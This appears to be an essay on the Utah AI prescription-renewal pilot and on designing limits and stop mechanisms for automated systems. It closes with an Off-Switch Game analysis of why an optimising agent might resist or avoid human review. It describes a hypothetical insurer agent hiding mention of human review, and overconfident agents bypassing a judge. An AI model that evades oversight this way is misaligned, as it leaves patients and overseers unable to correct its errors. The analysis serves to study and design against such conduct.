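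Suspending an automated insulin pump doesn't remove the insulin it has already given, which keeps working for several hours. Even a quick stop may come too late for a large dose, so designers also limit how much the pump can give. Leaving the pump off is dangerous too, so the safe alternative is usually a dose rate that the user and their clinician have chosen beforehand.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

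Medicare's WISeR pilot and California's law both leave medical refusals to clinicians but allow automated approvals. This division makes sense in insurance, where a wrong refusal usually hurts the patient more than a wrong approval does. It doesn't suit prescribing, because approving the wrong drug can injure someone.

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), the state had four AI pilots of this general kind by October, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

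The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 listed medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. Doctronic may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a pharmacy database. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health.

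Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal that worries them back to one. The system must also refer a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication.

Human review becomes lighter as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
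| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent |

Accounts of these thresholds differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that they apply to each group of medicines, which would mean much more review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples only 10 per cent of cases.

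Starting with full review is sound, but 250 patients are too few to reveal a rare danger. If one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, there is a 78 per cent chance that the first 250 will include no such case. Even after 1,250, the chance of having seen none is 29 per cent. Moving to the next phase should therefore depend on the harm each drug could cause as well as the number of successful renewals.

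### What Utah's results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, and that either the first or a second agreed with 97 per cent.

The second figure could only go up, because the second physician looked only at cases the first had not approved. If another physician had reviewed the 91 per cent that the first approved and rejected 9 per cent of them, both would have approved only about 83 per cent of all cases. The physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and both physicians could all agree and be wrong. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

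Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it escalated instead of renewing. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients unnecessary waits, but the company also saves money when fewer cases are escalated, so it should first measure how many of the extra approvals would be unsafe.

Nonalgorithmic cites later figures from an investigation by local journalists, covering January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If they reviewed 600 renewals, that is about one in 46. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, and the state is checking the company's results with ten volunteer clinicians. The state should also find out what happened to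 the other roughly 1,700 requests, because a count of bad renewals would not include a patient who gave up and stopped taking a drug.

The main argument about the pilot concerns patient information that the system lacks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a patient's full record may contain recent blood tests, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor has stopped the drug. The pharmacy database may contain none of these. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

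The office nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their records instead of requiring it. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could shut out the people who most need an easier way to renew prescriptions. Telehealth doctors and pharmacists also renew prescriptions without full records. The office added that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept, because the same memorandum proposed requiring laboratory results for three anti-clotting drugs on the list and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

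In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for an immediate suspension of the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but physicians won't be reviewing every refill in the third, so the state needs to decide now what evidence would make it suspend the pilot then.

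### Building in limits before launch

A designer can start by listing every act the system can take and asking how long each remains reversible.

| Act | What undoing it involves | Control before the act |
|---|---|---|
| Send an appointment reminder | A second message | A log |
| Approve a scan | Cancelling before the appointment | A limit on cost |
| Renew a drug for 30 days | Cancelling before the patient takes it | Health questions and a short supply |
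| Cut a benefit payment | Paying it back before the rent is due | Notice and a delay |
| Seize a tax refund | Returning it, perhaps years later | A person's approval |
| Withdraw life support | Impossible | No delegation |

A delay before an irreversible act helps only if the affected person knows about it and can use it. The welfare office might give two weeks' notice of a cut and hold the cut if the claimant replies. If the letter comes back undelivered, the two weeks shouldn't start. Delay is the wrong protection for an insulin pump because waiting can itself do harm. The pump's design should rely more on a cap on the dose.

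Caps should apply to the number of acts as well as their size. If the welfare office normally makes 50 cuts a day, the software could stop at 100 until someone has looked at a sample. A faulty update that tried to cut 3,000 payments overnight would then cut only 100. The office also needs a cap for each claimant, or the software could take $40 from the same person ten times without exceeding a $40 limit on each cut.

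A manager who can stop the whole system may hesitate because stopping it affects everyone. The affected person, or a clinician acting for them, should therefore be able to stop the system in that person's case without first proving an error. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion, which runs a Utah pilot for psychiatric drugs, must pass a patient to a human clinician if the system detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Quick reviews limit what anyone can gain by using a stop to stall, as they do when payments continue during an appeal. A stop should also only suspend a penalty, not trigger a payment.

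Whoever designs a way to stop an automated system also has to decide what happens to people who rely on it. A patient whose renewal goes to a physician on Friday evening may run out of tablets by Sunday. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency supply of many drugs without a prescriber's approval, so some patients would have time to find a doctor if the state ended the pilot tomorrow.

To reverse an action, staff need to know what the system did, which data and version it used, and where it sent the result. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, but exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that would require it to keep a medical record available to the patient. The log may help the state investigate, but it won't help a patient who wants to show her own doctor what she told the system. MiDAS also suggests that a system should not be allowed to penalise anyone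 over events so old that neither side still has the documents.

Finally, a named person should be responsible for each kind of action and have the power to stop it. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Nonalgorithmic notes that the company carries malpractice insurance. But a patient with a bad reaction might still have to work out whether to complain to the developer, a contracted physician, the pharmacy or the state, so the label should give one name and telephone number.

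### Why an optimising agent might resist a stop

These controls work only if the system doesn't keep people from using them. Suppose an insurer trains an AI agent to close claims and gives it a point for each one it closes. The agent earns nothing when a person takes over a claim, so training favours any behaviour that prevents takeovers. The agent might learn to mention human review at the end of a long message, after most patients have stopped reading. The scoring can produce this behaviour even if the agent has no fear of being switched off.

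*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies how to remove this incentive. In the game, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch the agent off. The agent's goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so.

Say the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

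| Agent's choice | If the act is good | If the act is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A perfect judge allows the good act and blocks the bad one, so deferring gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does better by leaving the switch alone, because it learns something about what the human wants from the human's decision to use it. More generally, deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the better of the other two choices.

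Real judges make mistakes. If the judge is wrong with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad, the value of deferring is:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

Since switching off gives 0, deferring is better than switching off only while *e* is below 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43. That is harder to achieve than it sounds because reviewers' mistakes aren't spread evenly. In the mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists about 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer who approves everything lets through both good and bad acts, so deferring to him is worth 6 − 8 = −2, the same as acting without asking.

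Confidence also weakens the agent's incentive to defer. If the agent estimates a 95 per cent chance that the act is good, acting at once looks worth 8.5 and deferring looks worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. It will now defer only to a judge who errs less than about 9.5 per cent of the time. If the true chance is still 60 per cent, it will bypass a judge who would have helped. A stop matters most when an agent has a mistaken model of what people want, but such an agent may ignore their attempts to stop it, as Ryan Carey (2018) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

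The basic game also assumes that asking has no drawback. If waiting for an answer loses 2 points, deferring is worth 4 − 14*e*, which is positive only if the judge's error rate is below about 29 per cent. Waiting is not the only drawback, since a user woken every five minutes by an insulin pump would soon become a tired and careless judge. The game further assumes that the judge knows enough to decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues show that when the agent and the human have different information, the agent may sometimes do better by avoiding the switch, even if the human is perfectly rational.

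The game also doesn't determine who the judge should be. The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt at any time. But the department was trying to recover money, so a debt that someone paid without arguing counted as +10, whether or not she owed it. An agent that deferred perfectly to that department would therefore have kept sending the notices.

Institutions shouldn't rely on incentives alone. An insurer, for example, can put its agent's payment limit in a separate system that the agent can't change, and automatically suspend the agent's access to a patient's file when she requests a review. It can test the suspension by triggering it during a quiet hour and counting how many letters still go out.
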